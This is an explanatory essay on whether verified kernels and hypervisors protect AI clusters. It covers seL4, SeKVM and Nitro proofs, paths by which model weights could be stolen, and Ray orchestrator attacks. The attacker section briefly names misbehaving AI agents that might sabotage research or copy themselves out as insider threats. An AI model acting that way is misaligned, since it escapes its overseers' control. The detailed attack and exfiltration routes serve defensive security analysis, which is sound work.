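# Do verified kernels and hypervisors make AI clusters more secure when most of the software above and beside them is unverified?

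## What runs in an AI cluster, and what does it mean to verify one layer of it?

An AI cluster is a group of servers, joined by fast networks, on which people train and run AI models. Each server holds several GPUs, the processors that do nearly all of the arithmetic, and a stack of software that gives them work. Python programs are at the top of the stack, an operating system is in the middle, and firmware, the software that manufacturers store inside the devices, is at the bottom. Engineers have formally verified a few of the low-level programs, which means that a machine-checked mathematical proof shows the program meets a written specification in every case the proof's model covers. The rest of the stack runs to millions of lines of code, mostly without such a proof, and an attacker can exploit flaws there instead.

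How much the proofs are worth therefore depends on what the unverified parts can do, and that takes some knowledge of the parts.

### The parts of a GPU server

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides an AI data center into four zones. The computing zone runs training and inference (using a trained model to get answers). The storage zone holds datasets and models, the access zone receives users and their requests, and the management zone holds job schedulers, identity services and monitoring.

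The top software layer on a server in the computing zone is a Python framework such as PyTorch, which supplies the building blocks of a model and the routines that run them on GPUs. To answer users' requests, operators add a serving engine such as the open-source vLLM, which groups requests and sends them to the GPUs. Both run as ordinary programs with no special rights over the machine, but they still have the model in their memory.

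These programs usually arrive in a container image, a package that also holds system libraries and CUDA, NVIDIA's toolkit for programming GPUs. Many teams build on the same prebuilt base images, and *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a change to one of them reaches every training job and serving deployment that inherits from it. A container runtime unpacks the image and starts the program with a restricted view of the server. The runtime normally has administrator ("root") rights, and ordinary containers on the same server share the server's kernel. Above the individual servers, an orchestrator such as Kubernetes, Slurm or Ray places and manages jobs across the cluster. Its agent on each server usually has root rights too, so whoever controls the orchestrator can start almost any program on any server.

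*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how NVIDIA's GPU software fits together by instrumenting the open parts and intercepting calls to the closed ones. The GPU driver consists of a closed-source user-mode driver, which loads into the application's process, and an open-source kernel-mode driver, which has the full privileges of the operating system. The kernel-mode driver communicates with small processors inside the GPU. One of them, the GPU System Processor, handles initialization and resource management with firmware that NVIDIA signs but does not publish. The server's operating system cannot observe what this firmware does.

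The kernel is the software that executes in the hardware's privileged mode, a customary definition repeated in *Comprehensive formal verification of an OS microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014). It can read and write all of the machine's memory. On AI servers the kernel is nearly always Linux, and every module loaded into Linux, including the GPU driver, has the same power as the kernel itself.

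A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one server, keeps them apart, and has more privilege than the kernels inside them. Some designs put a smaller component, called an isolation engine, beneath the hypervisor, and only this engine controls access to the virtual machines' memory. Many AI servers have neither. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPU servers, runs Kubernetes directly on the hardware with no hypervisor, citing performance and lower latency among its reasons. Google Cloud's *Create an AI-optimized instance with A4X Max* likewise describes a four-GPU machine offered as "bare metal", meaning the customer gets the whole physical server. Eighteen of these machines form a 72-GPU unit, and a full block has 1,800 GPUs.

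The network interface moves data between servers, and in AI clusters it does so by reading and writing memory on another server without involving that server's processor. In some clouds the network card is itself a computer. CoreWeave fits each server with a data processing unit, a card with its own processor cores that are isolated from the host's, and uses it to keep tenants (customers or teams whose workloads share a cluster) apart. Because the server has no hypervisor, this card handles much of what a hypervisor would otherwise do.

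The last component is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the server board that administrators use to run the server remotely. It works independently of the operating system and has its own network. Guo and Tomlinson note that it can change boot settings, install firmware and control how the machine starts. Malicious code in the boot firmware, UEFI, is similarly hard to remove because it can survive a wiped disk and a fresh operating system.

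### What a proof covers

Suppose a kernel hands out memory in pages, and each page has one owner. The kernel keeps two records: owner[p], the tenant who owns page p, and map[t], the set of pages that tenant t can reach. A tiny function grants access:

```
grant(p, t):
    if owner[p] == t:
        add p to map[t]
```

The specification is the precise statement of what the program must do. Here it could be that for every page p and tenant t, if p is in map[t], then owner[p] = t. The proof is by induction. When the machine starts, every map is empty, so the statement holds. The function adds a page only after checking the owner and changes nothing else, so if the statement held before a call, it holds afterwards. It therefore holds after every possible sequence of calls. Testing could not cover all these cases, because a million pages and a hundred tenants allow a hundred million different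 calls from any one state, and there are too many states to test.

If we add a second function, transfer(p, u), that sets owner[p] to a new tenant u, the induction fails because the old owner still has p in its map. The proof checker rejects the proof until the programmer changes transfer to remove p from the old owner's map first. Much of the value of verification comes from finding bugs like this, which are easy to miss in review.

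The corrected code can still leak data. The specification doesn't mention the page's contents, so the new owner may read whatever the old one left there, and the proof is still valid. Guo and Tomlinson list a real counterpart among the threats to AI data centers, in which GPU memory still holds one tenant's data when the next tenant's task begins. The seL4 Foundation, which looks after the best-known verified kernel, warns that proofs show "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want". The seL4 proofs therefore cover two security properties as well as correct behaviour. Integrity means that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality means that nobody can read it without permission.

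Direct memory access (DMA) leaves another gap, which matters a great deal in a machine full of GPUs and fast network cards. Many devices use DMA to read or write the server's memory without going through the processor, so a network card told to copy page p will copy it whatever map[t] contains. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which memory each device can reach, but it has to be programmed correctly. A proof must either cover that programming or assume that devices access only the memory they should. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* therefore requires that a driver using DMA either have its own proof or sit behind a verified component that checks its accesses.

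A security property's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the property to hold. For "no tenant reads another's page", this includes the processor, the whole kernel, the firmware that booted it, and any device that the IOMMU does not confine. Verifying the kernel does not remove it from the base, but gives more reason to rely on it. The base also differs from property to property. For example, under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for its confidential-computing software, users depend on the platform operator to keep the service running but do not have to trust the operator with unencrypted weights.

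The example also doesn't specify who fills in the owner table. In a cluster, the control plane does this. It is the software that decides who may run what, where, and with which keys. If its records list an attacker as the owner of a page, grant will give the attacker the page and still satisfy its specification. The tensor data path is the software and devices that move and compute on weights, activations (a model's intermediate results) and gradients (the corrections that training applies to the weights). It contains most of the code and accounts for nearly all of the speed.

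A trusted execution environment is a region protected by the processor or GPU whose contents the host's operating system and hypervisor cannot read. When it encloses a whole virtual machine, it is called a confidential VM. Attestation is a signed report from the hardware stating which software the machine loaded, and a key server can require this report before releasing a key. Attestation differs from verification because it identifies the software without showing that it is correct, so an accurate report can describe a program full of bugs.

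### Three workloads

What a verified layer can do depends heavily on who shares the machine, and three arrangements cover most of the ground.

- **(a) One owner's training job on whole servers.** An AI company runs one job across hundreds or thousands of servers for weeks. No other customer's code is on those servers, and often there is no hypervisor.
- **(b) A GPU cloud where tenants rent virtual machines on shared hardware.** The share can be small: NVIDIA advertises capacity on Google Cloud down to one-eighth of a GPU. A hypervisor stands between strangers.
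- **(c) A pool of sandboxes that run code written by AI agents**, that is, by models that act on their own through tools and commands. The operator has to assume that any of this code could be hostile. Most of it is short-lived and has no need of the weights.

Sandboxes differ considerably in how they isolate code. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for AI agents, compares the options. In a plain container, the agent's code sends requests directly to the host's kernel. A user-space kernel such as gVisor intercepts those requests and handles most of them itself. A virtual machine gives the code its own kernel behind a hardware-enforced boundary, but this somewhat hinders agents whose task is to work on the host.

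### What attackers want, and who they are

The main asset is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research institute RAND that defined five security levels for protecting weights, calls them the "crown jewels" of an AI organization. Next come user data, which includes prompts, answers, and accompanying documents, and then cryptographic keys. A model with 405 billion parameters takes up roughly 810 gigabytes and needs about eleven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit link, while the key that decrypts it can be 32 bytes long and fit in one network packet. An attacker with the key still needs the encrypted file, but operators often protect that file less strongly because it is useless without the key.

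Some attackers want to do damage rather than steal. Correct results are an asset because a changed weight or gradient can spoil a model without anyone noticing. Computing time is also an asset because attackers can use it for themselves or waste it.

An outsider has no account beyond what any user gets, and starts by sending requests or finding an exposed service. A co-tenant already runs code on the same cluster, perhaps on the same GPU. An insider has legitimate access as an employee, contractor or administrator. A compromised supplier delivers the attack in a product, as in December 2022, when a malicious package named torchtriton got into PyTorch's dependencies. The last attacker is a misbehaving AI agent, which Guo and Tomlinson class with the insiders because it acts autonomously inside the system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) does the same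 for models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out.

That draft standard is for Security Level 5, RAND's highest, which is meant to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with up to $1 billion. Most clusters face much less. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, instead sorts attackers by access, from people who can only send requests to people with physical access to the hardware. This scale is more useful for judging proofs about software, because those proofs don't cover an attacker who can attach a probe to the memory bus.

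### One request, and everything that can read the weights

A server in workload (b) could be a virtual machine with four GPUs that serves a model with vLLM. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, this setup has six processes: one API server, one engine core and four GPU workers.

The weights must be loaded before any request arrives. Loading code fetches the encrypted weights file from storage, gets a key from a key management service, and decrypts the file in the server's main memory. Each worker then loads its share, which the GPU copies into its own memory by DMA. A user's prompt comes in through a gateway in the access zone, which checks it, routes it, and may log it. The prompt then passes through the network card and the kernel to the API server, which turns it into tokens, the numbers that stand for pieces of text. The engine core chooses which requests to run in the next step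 and dispatches the work to the four workers. Each worker calls PyTorch, which calls CUDA and the driver, and the GPUs multiply weights by activations and exchange partial results with each other. The output tokens travel back the same way.

The weights are in plaintext (unencrypted) when they are multiplied. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that the arithmetic needs the actual values, and that methods for computing on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for models of this size. The table lists what can read the weights, directly or with one further step. Its right-hand column assumes a confidential VM and a GPU with matching protection switched on.

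| Component | Ordinary server | Confidential VM and GPU |
|---|---|---|
| GPU worker process, with PyTorch, the serving engine, every imported package and the user-mode driver | Yes: the weights pass through its memory | Yes |
| Kernel inside the virtual machine, with the GPU's kernel-mode driver | Yes: it can read all processes | Yes |
| GPU and its firmware | Yes | Yes |
| Processor and its microcode | Yes | Yes |
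| Container runtime and orchestrator agent | Yes: root rights let them enter the container | Only if they run inside the confidential VM |
| Hypervisor and host operating system | Yes: they can read the virtual machine's memory | No, by design |
| Network card and other devices with DMA | Yes, wherever the IOMMU lets them | No: they reach only a buffer of encrypted data |
| Boot firmware and BMC | Yes, by changing what the server boots | No, by design |
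| Key management service and whoever sets its rules | Yes, together with the stored file | Yes, unless the service ties the key to the protected environment and nobody outside can change that rule |

The API server and the engine core are missing because they handle tokens and scheduling and do not load the weights. But they commonly run in the same container and under the same user account as the workers, so an attacker who takes over one of them could probably take over the rest with little extra effort.

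The attack in the last row requires no software bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights, edits the key service's policy to grant access, and decrypts them through the normal interface. As for the right-hand column, Gu and colleagues stress that any compromise of the confidential VM also undermines the GPU's protection, and NVIDIA states that its design does not defend against vulnerable inference code inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter design in which the accelerator decrypts the weights itself, so the server's processor passes along only encrypted data. That would remove the worker process and both kernels from the list.

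A proof about one component covers only that component. In the GPU cloud, a verified hypervisor gives a tenant good reason to believe that a neighbour cannot use a flaw in that hypervisor to reach the weights, but the worker process is as exposed as before. A training job on whole servers may have no hypervisor to verify, and its kernel is ordinary Linux. In the sandbox pool, the weights should not be on the server, so the sandbox boundary has to protect the host, the neighbouring sandboxes, and any credentials that give access to the rest of the cluster.

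## What has been proved about kernels and hypervisors, and what do the proofs assume?

Three verified systems come closest to the kernels and hypervisors of an AI cluster. seL4 is a very small kernel that began as an Australian research project. SeKVM is a version of KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that researchers at Columbia University reorganized around a verified core. The Nitro Isolation Engine runs underneath the hypervisor of Amazon Web Services (AWS) in its commercial cloud. All three proofs concern the processor's registers and the server's main memory, and none covers what happens inside a GPU.

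### seL4, from specification to machine code

seL4 is a microkernel: only a minimum of code runs in the processor's privileged mode, and file systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary processes that the kernel keeps apart. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts the kernel at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, while mainstream operating systems have tens of millions.

seL4's proof is a chain of refinements. A program refines a specification when the specification allows everything the program can do. The abstract specification at the top of the chain describes in formal logic what each system call does to the machine. The executable specification below it adds the data structures and algorithms, and the C code is at the bottom. The team proved each link in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. If the abstract specification never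 lets a process write to a page without permission, the C code never does either.

The C code still has to be compiled. seL4 uses GCC, which has hundreds of thousands of lines of code and probably some bugs, and which may give ambiguous C a different meaning from the one used in the proof. The seL4 developers therefore use a separate set of tools to prove that the compiled machine code has the same meaning that the C code had in the proof. This technique, translation validation, removes the compiler from the trusted computing base.

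As long as their assumptions hold, the seL4 proofs together rule out the usual ways of attacking a kernel from inside the machine, including buffer overflows, crashes on strange arguments, and corrupted return addresses.

The team proved that seL4's specification has two security properties, integrity and confidentiality, then extended the proofs to the code. Both theorems depend on capabilities, which are tokens the kernel stores for a process. Each capability gives the process certain rights to one object, such as permission to read one page. The integrity theorem shows that whatever a process does, including making any system call with any arguments, it can change only the objects its capabilities allow it to change. The confidentiality theorem shows that it can learn the contents of only the objects its capabilities allow it to read. Another result, about availability, is that a hostile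 process can't exhaust the kernel's memory and starve the others. After it starts, seL4 allocates no memory for its own use, so a process that wants a new thread or page table has to supply the memory itself.

These theorems hold only for particular configurations. The confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be off and a scheduler that gives each partition fixed turns, since interrupts and variable scheduling could both carry signals between partitions. In March 2026, Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors to be finished by mid-2026. For the Intel and AMD processors in many GPU servers, the project has long had only the proof that the C code is correct, without the security theorems or a proof linking the C code to the machine code.

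The proofs also cover only a single processor core, while AWS's Graviton5 has 192. The planned solution is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4, but verification of that design is still in progress. The version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task can use is unverified too, and Heiser expects that proof in 2027.

Running an AI workload on seL4 would require a lot of other software, because the kernel comes with no drivers. Heiser describes running an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine and using the IOMMU to confine the driver's device. NVIDIA's driver would presumably have to run this way. The kernel would then protect the rest of the server from a hijacked GPU driver, but the driver would still control the GPU that holds the weights.

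### An isolation theorem in symbols

Confidentiality needs a more careful definition than integrity, because stolen data looks the same after the theft as before. The standard definition compares two runs of a machine that differ only in a secret. If another tenant can tell the runs apart, the secret has leaked. This property has the name noninterference, and Li, Li and colleagues, in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, proved a version of it for SeKVM in 2021. In simplified form, for every p, σ₁ and σ₂:

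> If V(σ₁, p) = V(σ₂, p), then V(T(σ₁), p) = V(T(σ₂), p).

- σ₁ and σ₂ (sigma) are two complete states of the machine, with the contents of all registers and memory at one moment.
- p is the observer: a virtual machine, or the untrusted part of the hypervisor.
- V(σ, p) is what p can see in state σ, mainly its own registers and the memory pages it owns.
- T(σ) is the state one step later. A step runs from one moment when p is active to the next, and includes whatever the other virtual machines do in between.

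Suppose virtual machine m holds a model's weights, and σ₁ and σ₂ differ only in those weights. The weights are not part of p's view, so V(σ₁, p) = V(σ₂, p). By the theorem, the two views are still equal after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. So no program inside p can compute anything that depends on the weights.

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* gives a small example of a confidentiality violation. A machine has one public register and one private register, and an observer sees only the public one. A program writes 1 to the public register only if the private register holds a certain value. Suppose two states both start with 0 in the public register, but only one has the private value that triggers the write. They look identical to the observer before the program runs and different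 afterwards, so the observer can work out the private value even though the program never copied it.

Integrity is the mirror image. Keep m's own data fixed and let everyone else behave differently, and m's view should come out the same.

Real virtual machines also release data on purpose. A machine might encrypt a file and put the result in a shared page for the hypervisor to send over the network. Different secrets give different encrypted bytes, so the strict theorem would fail even though the release is harmless. To keep intentional releases out of the comparison, Li and colleagues' proof replaces the released data with a value that depends only on the state of whatever reads it.

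The SeKVM proof assumes that a virtual machine does not leak its own private data, whether on purpose or by accident. On an AI server, an attacker who takes over the PyTorch worker inside a virtual machine could therefore send the model weights out through that machine's network connection without violating the theorem.

### SeKVM: a small core under Linux

KVM and the Linux kernel around it have more than two million lines of code, far too many to verify. Li and colleagues split them into KCore, which has 3,800 lines plus a cryptographic library that others had already verified, and KServ, which contains the whole host Linux kernel and most of KVM. KCore runs at the privilege level that Arm processors reserve for hypervisors, and KServ runs one level below, where it can't read the memory of virtual machines. The split changed only about 1,500 lines of existing KVM code.

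Memory allocation shows how the two parts divide the work:

1. A virtual machine touches an address that has no physical page behind it yet, and the processor switches to KCore.
2. KCore saves the machine's registers in its own private memory and starts KServ.
3. KServ picks a free page and passes its number to KCore.
4. KCore looks the page up in its own ownership table and refuses it if it belongs to another virtual machine or to KCore.
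5. KCore removes the page from KServ's reach, maps it for the virtual machine, and resumes the machine.

KServ does the complicated part without access to the data. When the page becomes free, KCore overwrites it with zeros before KServ can reuse it, which closes the gap in the earlier grant example. KCore also controls the IOMMU, so a device assigned to KServ or to one virtual machine can't use DMA to reach another's private memory.

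The theorem holds for every possible KServ, so a proof about 3,800 lines can protect all of the virtual machines. The proof models KServ as any program that reads and writes its own memory and calls KCore in any order with any arguments. KCore's interface has 20 calls and five handlers for events such as page faults. The proof still applies if an attacker takes over the host's Linux kernel, because the compromised kernel is also such a program.

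Machines with several cores made the proof harder. Here is a faulty update of a page table, simplified from one in the paper:

```
map_page(vm, guest_page, real_page):
    lock(table[vm])
    table[vm][guest_page] = real_page + 1
    table[vm][guest_page] = real_page
    unlock(table[vm])
```

The table ends up correct, and the lock keeps the rest of KCore away from it during the update. But the processor's address-translation hardware does not check software locks. For an instant, the same virtual machine running on another core can read page real_page + 1, which may belong to another virtual machine. This code would pass a proof that compares only the table before and after the update. Li and colleagues therefore require the specification to include every value that another core could observe during an update. The faulty code exposes three successive mappings instead of the two exposed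 by a correct update, so the proof fails.

The work also found five bugs in earlier versions of SeKVM. In one, when KServ offered a 2-megabyte page, KCore checked the owner of only the first of its 512 small pages. In another, KServ's devices could keep DMA access to memory that KCore had already assigned to a virtual machine. The noninterference proofs exposed most of the bugs after the code had been shown to match its specification, because the specification itself allowed the leaks. I think this is good evidence for proving security as well as correctness.

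With this protection, basic switches between a virtual machine and the hypervisor took 17% to 28% more processor cycles than in unmodified KVM, though Li and colleagues describe the slowdown on real applications as modest. The theorem does not guarantee that a virtual machine will keep running, because KServ still schedules the virtual machines and an attacker who controls it can stop one altogether. The proof also counts only registers and main memory as a machine's private data. KCore can confine a GPU's DMA to the virtual machine that rents it, but the theorem does not cover data that a tenant leaves in the GPU's own memory.

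### The Nitro Isolation Engine

AWS designed and built its engine from scratch so that it could be verified. Mulligan (2025) announced it to other researchers in *Nitro Isolation Engine* in December 2025, and it became generally available on Graviton5 servers in June 2026.

Its power comes from controlling the second-stage page tables. On a server with virtual machines, the processor translates each memory address twice. The guest's kernel manages the first stage, which turns a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address. The second stage turns that into a real physical address. Whatever a guest writes into its first-stage tables, it can reach only the memory that the second stage allows.

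The Nitro Hypervisor used to manage this boundary itself. It still creates and schedules virtual machines and allocates resources, but it no longer has the privilege to access a guest's memory or registers. For any operation that needs such access, it has to call the engine, which checks the call before acting. AWS markets the result as the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers the engine, and most of the hypervisor remains unverified. The design is reasonable because the unverified part cannot access customer data directly.

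Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, groups what AWS proved into four properties:

- Confidentiality and integrity: nobody without authorization can read or change a guest's private data.
- Functional correctness: every verified hypercall (a call from a guest or the hypervisor into the engine) does what its specification requires.
- Absence of runtime errors: the code never stops because of an illegal operation.
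- Memory safety: the code has no buffer overflows, null-pointer errors or out-of-bounds accesses.

The engineers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust and gave each function a contract, which lists what must be true before the function runs and what will be true afterwards. The proof shows that each function always finishes and always meets its contract. In an example from Amazon Science, the engine receives a request to turn on a virtual processor that is already running. The contract requires the engine to return a particular error code and leave everything else in the system unchanged. Even this takes a long formula, because "everything else" includes all of the machine's state. A separate noninterference proof covers confidentiality, with allowances for data that a guest may release.

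Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025. By the June 2026 release they had grown to 330,000.

The proof covers part of the engine. In June, Saidi said it covered only the hypercalls that start, run and tear down a virtual machine. Becker, Chong and colleagues, presenting the work at a theorem-proving conference in 2026, add guest power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults. They list PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller as future work. GPUs are PCI devices, so PCI device management is the missing part that an AI server would need most.

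The isolation engine probably protects no GPU or accelerator instance yet. AWS has announced it only for Graviton5 machines. By the end of August 2026 these included the M9g, C9g and R9g families, which AWS sells for general computing, processor-heavy work and memory-heavy work, and none of them has a GPU. The accelerator servers use other processors, as far as AWS has listed them. AWS's *Specifications for Amazon EC2 accelerated computing instances* lists Intel hosts for the Trn2 machines, which carry AWS's Trainium AI chips. The newest GPU servers, the P7 UltraServers, run on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform (Buck, 2026, *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2*), which has NVIDIA's Vera processor. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports AWS's chief executive praising Nitro's security for GPU customers, with no mention of the isolation engine.

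The engine could already help with workload (c), the pool of sandboxes for code written by AI agents, because most of that code needs no GPU. The benefit depends on how the operator divides the work, since the engine separates rented virtual machines from each other. Fifty containers inside one virtual machine would still share an unverified Linux kernel.

| | seL4 | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
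|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the verified code | C | C and assembly | Rust |
| Size of the proof | over 1 million lines | 32,700 lines | about 330,000 lines |
| Several processor cores | not yet | yes | yes |
| Compiler | checked, on some processors | assumed correct | assumed correct |
| Device access to memory | outside the kernel proof | covered, through the IOMMU | PCI device management not yet covered |

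### What the proofs assume

The compiler row in the table matters less than it may seem to. A compiler bug could open a hole in a memory check, but an attacker would have to find one in a small program that AWS and others also test heavily. SeKVM has a further gap, because Li and colleagues proved the C and the assembly code separately and had no verified compiler to connect the two.

All three proofs assume that the hardware works as its manual describes. Arm and RISC-V have published formal descriptions of their instruction sets, and seL4's machine-code proof connects to them, but nothing guarantees that a particular chip matches its description. The standard counterexample is Rowhammer, in which a program reads the same memory rows repeatedly until bits flip in neighboring rows. If a flipped bit is in a page table, a virtual machine can gain access to a page that no software gave it.

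The seL4 proofs also assume that the boot code is correct, and SeKVM's proofs assume that the system was benign when someone first stored its keys and signatures. If malicious firmware loads a modified kernel, the proof doesn't apply to the kernel that is running. Attestation can help detect this.

Someone also has to configure the system correctly, as with the owner table in the grant example. seL4 gives control of all free memory to the first process it starts, and that process hands out capabilities to the rest. A mistake by that process can give two tenants the same page even though every theorem still holds. The Nitro engine similarly enforces the boundaries between virtual machines but doesn't decide which customer should get which machine.

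A proof can establish that a kernel or hypervisor limits which addresses a GPU or network card can use, but it can't guarantee what the device does with data it is allowed to receive. This gap is exploited by attacks through drivers and firmware, which a later section covers.

Timing channels are a gap in the theorem. Two virtual machines that share a processor cache can affect each other's speed. Suppose m's secret determines which cache lines m uses. A neighbour p can fill the cache, wait, and time its own reads, and the slow reads show which lines m displaced. Every value in p's memory and registers is the same in both runs, so V(σ₁, p) = V(σ₂, p) and noninterference holds, even though p has learned about m's secret. To rule this out, the machine model would have to include time, which instruction-set descriptions deliberately omit. Li and colleagues exclude side channels from their threat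 model, and Heiser describes work on timing protection for seL4 as in progress. AWS relies instead on how it places customers. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes a design in which customers' machines never share the processor's L1 and L2 caches or its threads. This looks like a good defence against the best-known attacks, but it is an engineering rule, not part of the proof.

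### Bugs at the edge of verified code

The best evidence of how often such assumptions fail comes from a different kind of software, systems that keep data consistent across several servers. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested the code of three verified systems of this kind, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers and some that returned wrong results to clients.

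Most of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the operating system, the disk and the network. For example, the proof assumed that this layer passed messages along faithfully, but it didn't always do so. Other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. Fonseca and colleagues then built a testing toolkit aimed at these parts, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

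The study found no errors in the distributed protocols, the part that the proofs covered. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, so this is a strong result for verification. It also suggests testing the interface and each written assumption.

The comparison with hypervisors is imperfect. An isolation engine has a narrower job than a distributed database, and its developers have had years to learn from these mistakes, but its edge includes an entire processor and every device attached to it. AWS uses testing alongside its proofs. Mulligan mentions randomized tests of stated properties and a separate automated checker for Rust, and Saidi describes testing as the way to cover what verification hasn't reached. AWS plans to let outside parties inspect the source code and proofs, while seL4's are already public.

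### From the specification to the world

Even if every assumption held, a proof would show only that the code meets its specification, not that the system does what people want. For example, a model's owner wants to prevent anyone from copying the weights, but the theorem is only that no virtual machine can read another's private memory. An attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account, as in the key-service attack above, can copy the weights even though the theorem still holds.

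Advocates of verification mostly accept that no proof can capture everything people expect of a specification, because, as Heiser writes, those expectations are "inherently informal". They usually respond by proving more about the specification, as the seL4 team did with integrity and confidentiality. SeKVM's bugs suggest that this works well when the desired property is easy to write down, such as "no two tenants own the same page".

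Some advocates make a more modest case, which I think is the better one. They treat a verified component as one layer among several, useful because it rules out a class of attacks, though an attacker can still exploit side channels, false assumptions in the proofs and the rest of the system. A few are more ambitious and want to model the physical world formally too, so that a specification could include the hardware's physics or an intruder in the building. That seems a long way off for a data center.

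The disagreement matters less for memory isolation than for anything closer to the model. People can agree on a precise rule for who owns a page of memory. It is much harder to write a rule that lets a serving engine send answers to users but forbids it to send out the weights a few bytes at a time, because the virtual machine itself sends the data out in both cases.

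## How do attackers get in through AI frameworks and orchestrators, and would a verified kernel have stopped them?

In the best-documented attacks on AI clusters since 2023, the attackers mostly got in above the kernel. Some submitted jobs to an orchestrator that required no login. Security researchers have also shown that outsiders could take over a serving engine with a single message, and that a misconfigured access key could expose one tenant's data to another.

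To judge how much a proof would have changed the outcome of an attack, it helps to ask which security property broke, whether any kernel or hypervisor specification includes that property, and whether the attack would have succeeded against a perfect kernel. A perfect kernel does everything Linux does, has no bugs, and enforces exactly the permissions that the operator sets. No such kernel exists, so the last question can overstate what verification would prevent. An attack that succeeds against the perfect kernel would also succeed against a real verified kernel with the same permissions.

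### Ray's open job interface

Ray, an open-source orchestrator for Python programs, accepts jobs through a web interface. In the attacks described here, that interface required no login, so anyone who could reach it over the network could run a program on the cluster with Ray's rights. Vulnerability databases list this as CVE-2023-48022 (a CVE number identifies one publicly known flaw), but Ray's maintainers dispute that it is a flaw. They built Ray for closed, trusted networks and tell users to enforce security outside the cluster.

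Many users left the interface open to the internet anyway. Attackers were exploiting it by late 2023, and the security company Oligo made the attacks public in March 2024 under the name ShadowRay. Oligo reported that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers, where they mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data out of running AI workloads. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign by a different group. Oligo found it in early November 2025, and it may have started in September 2024.

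The second campaign relied mainly on Ray's normal features. The attackers first sent tiny jobs to addresses all over the internet. Each job made the server that ran it contact a site the attackers monitored, which gave them a list of servers that would run their code. Another job used Ray to list the machines in the cluster and start the malware on each one. A third counted the processors and GPUs and took about 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's work that the theft was hard to notice. When a job failed, the attackers could read the error message in Ray's dashboard and fix it.

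The attackers particularly wanted clusters with NVIDIA A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour. On one such cluster, a miner held 23.9 gigabytes of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed 0% GPU use. GitLab, which hosted the malware, removed it on November 5, but the group had moved to GitHub by November 10.

Lumelsky and Elbaz put the number of Ray servers open to the internet at more than 230,000, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. The number of victims is smaller and unknown. Some of the servers are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and Oligo confirmed only a portion of the total as vulnerable or compromised. No version of Ray directly fixes CVE-2023-48022, so operators have to close off the interface themselves.

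The attack broke the rule that only authorized people may start jobs, which kernel specifications don't contain. seL4's integrity theorem limits a process to what its capabilities allow, but the Ray process needs permission to start programs and use the GPUs in order to run jobs. Even a perfect kernel would therefore have run the miner just as it ran the owner's training job. The fault was in the control plane, like a wrong entry in the owner table of the grant example.

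A later Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, put even computers that are not on the open internet at risk. Developers often run Ray on their own machines, where outsiders can't contact it directly but a web browser on the same machine can. To block requests from web pages, Ray rejected any request whose User-Agent, the text a program uses to identify itself, began with "Mozilla", as browsers' User-Agents normally do. In Firefox and Safari, however, a script on a web page can change that text. Attackers could combine this with DNS rebinding, which makes a website's name point to the visitor's own machine. They could then run commands on the machine of a developer who visited a malicious page or merely received a malicious advertisement. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) adds that attackers can also use the flaw against other Ray servers on the same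 network.

*CVE-2025-62593 Detail*, a November 2025 entry in the US government's vulnerability database NVD, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and says that Ray 2.52.0 fixes it. Nine months later, on August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The flaw's record in the open database OSV (2025) links to the catalog entry. CISA doesn't publish how attackers used a flaw or how often, so the scale of the attacks is unknown.

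The catalog is better evidence here than reports of attempted attacks. Godinho, in *RondoDox Botnet*, describes a network of hijacked devices whose operators tried the Ray flaw on his company's honeypots on November 24, 2025, two days before the flaw was officially published. The attempts could not have worked, because Ray's check would have rejected the botnet's requests, whose User-Agent line began with "Mozilla".

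A perfect kernel would not have protected a developer whose browser was allowed to contact Ray. Either that kernel or ordinary Linux could have blocked the connection, but only if someone had thought to add a rule against it.

### Why loading a pickle runs the sender's code

A serving engine's processes, which often run on several servers, have to send each other Python objects. The sender turns an object into bytes, and the receiver rebuilds the object from them. Python's built-in tool for this is pickle.

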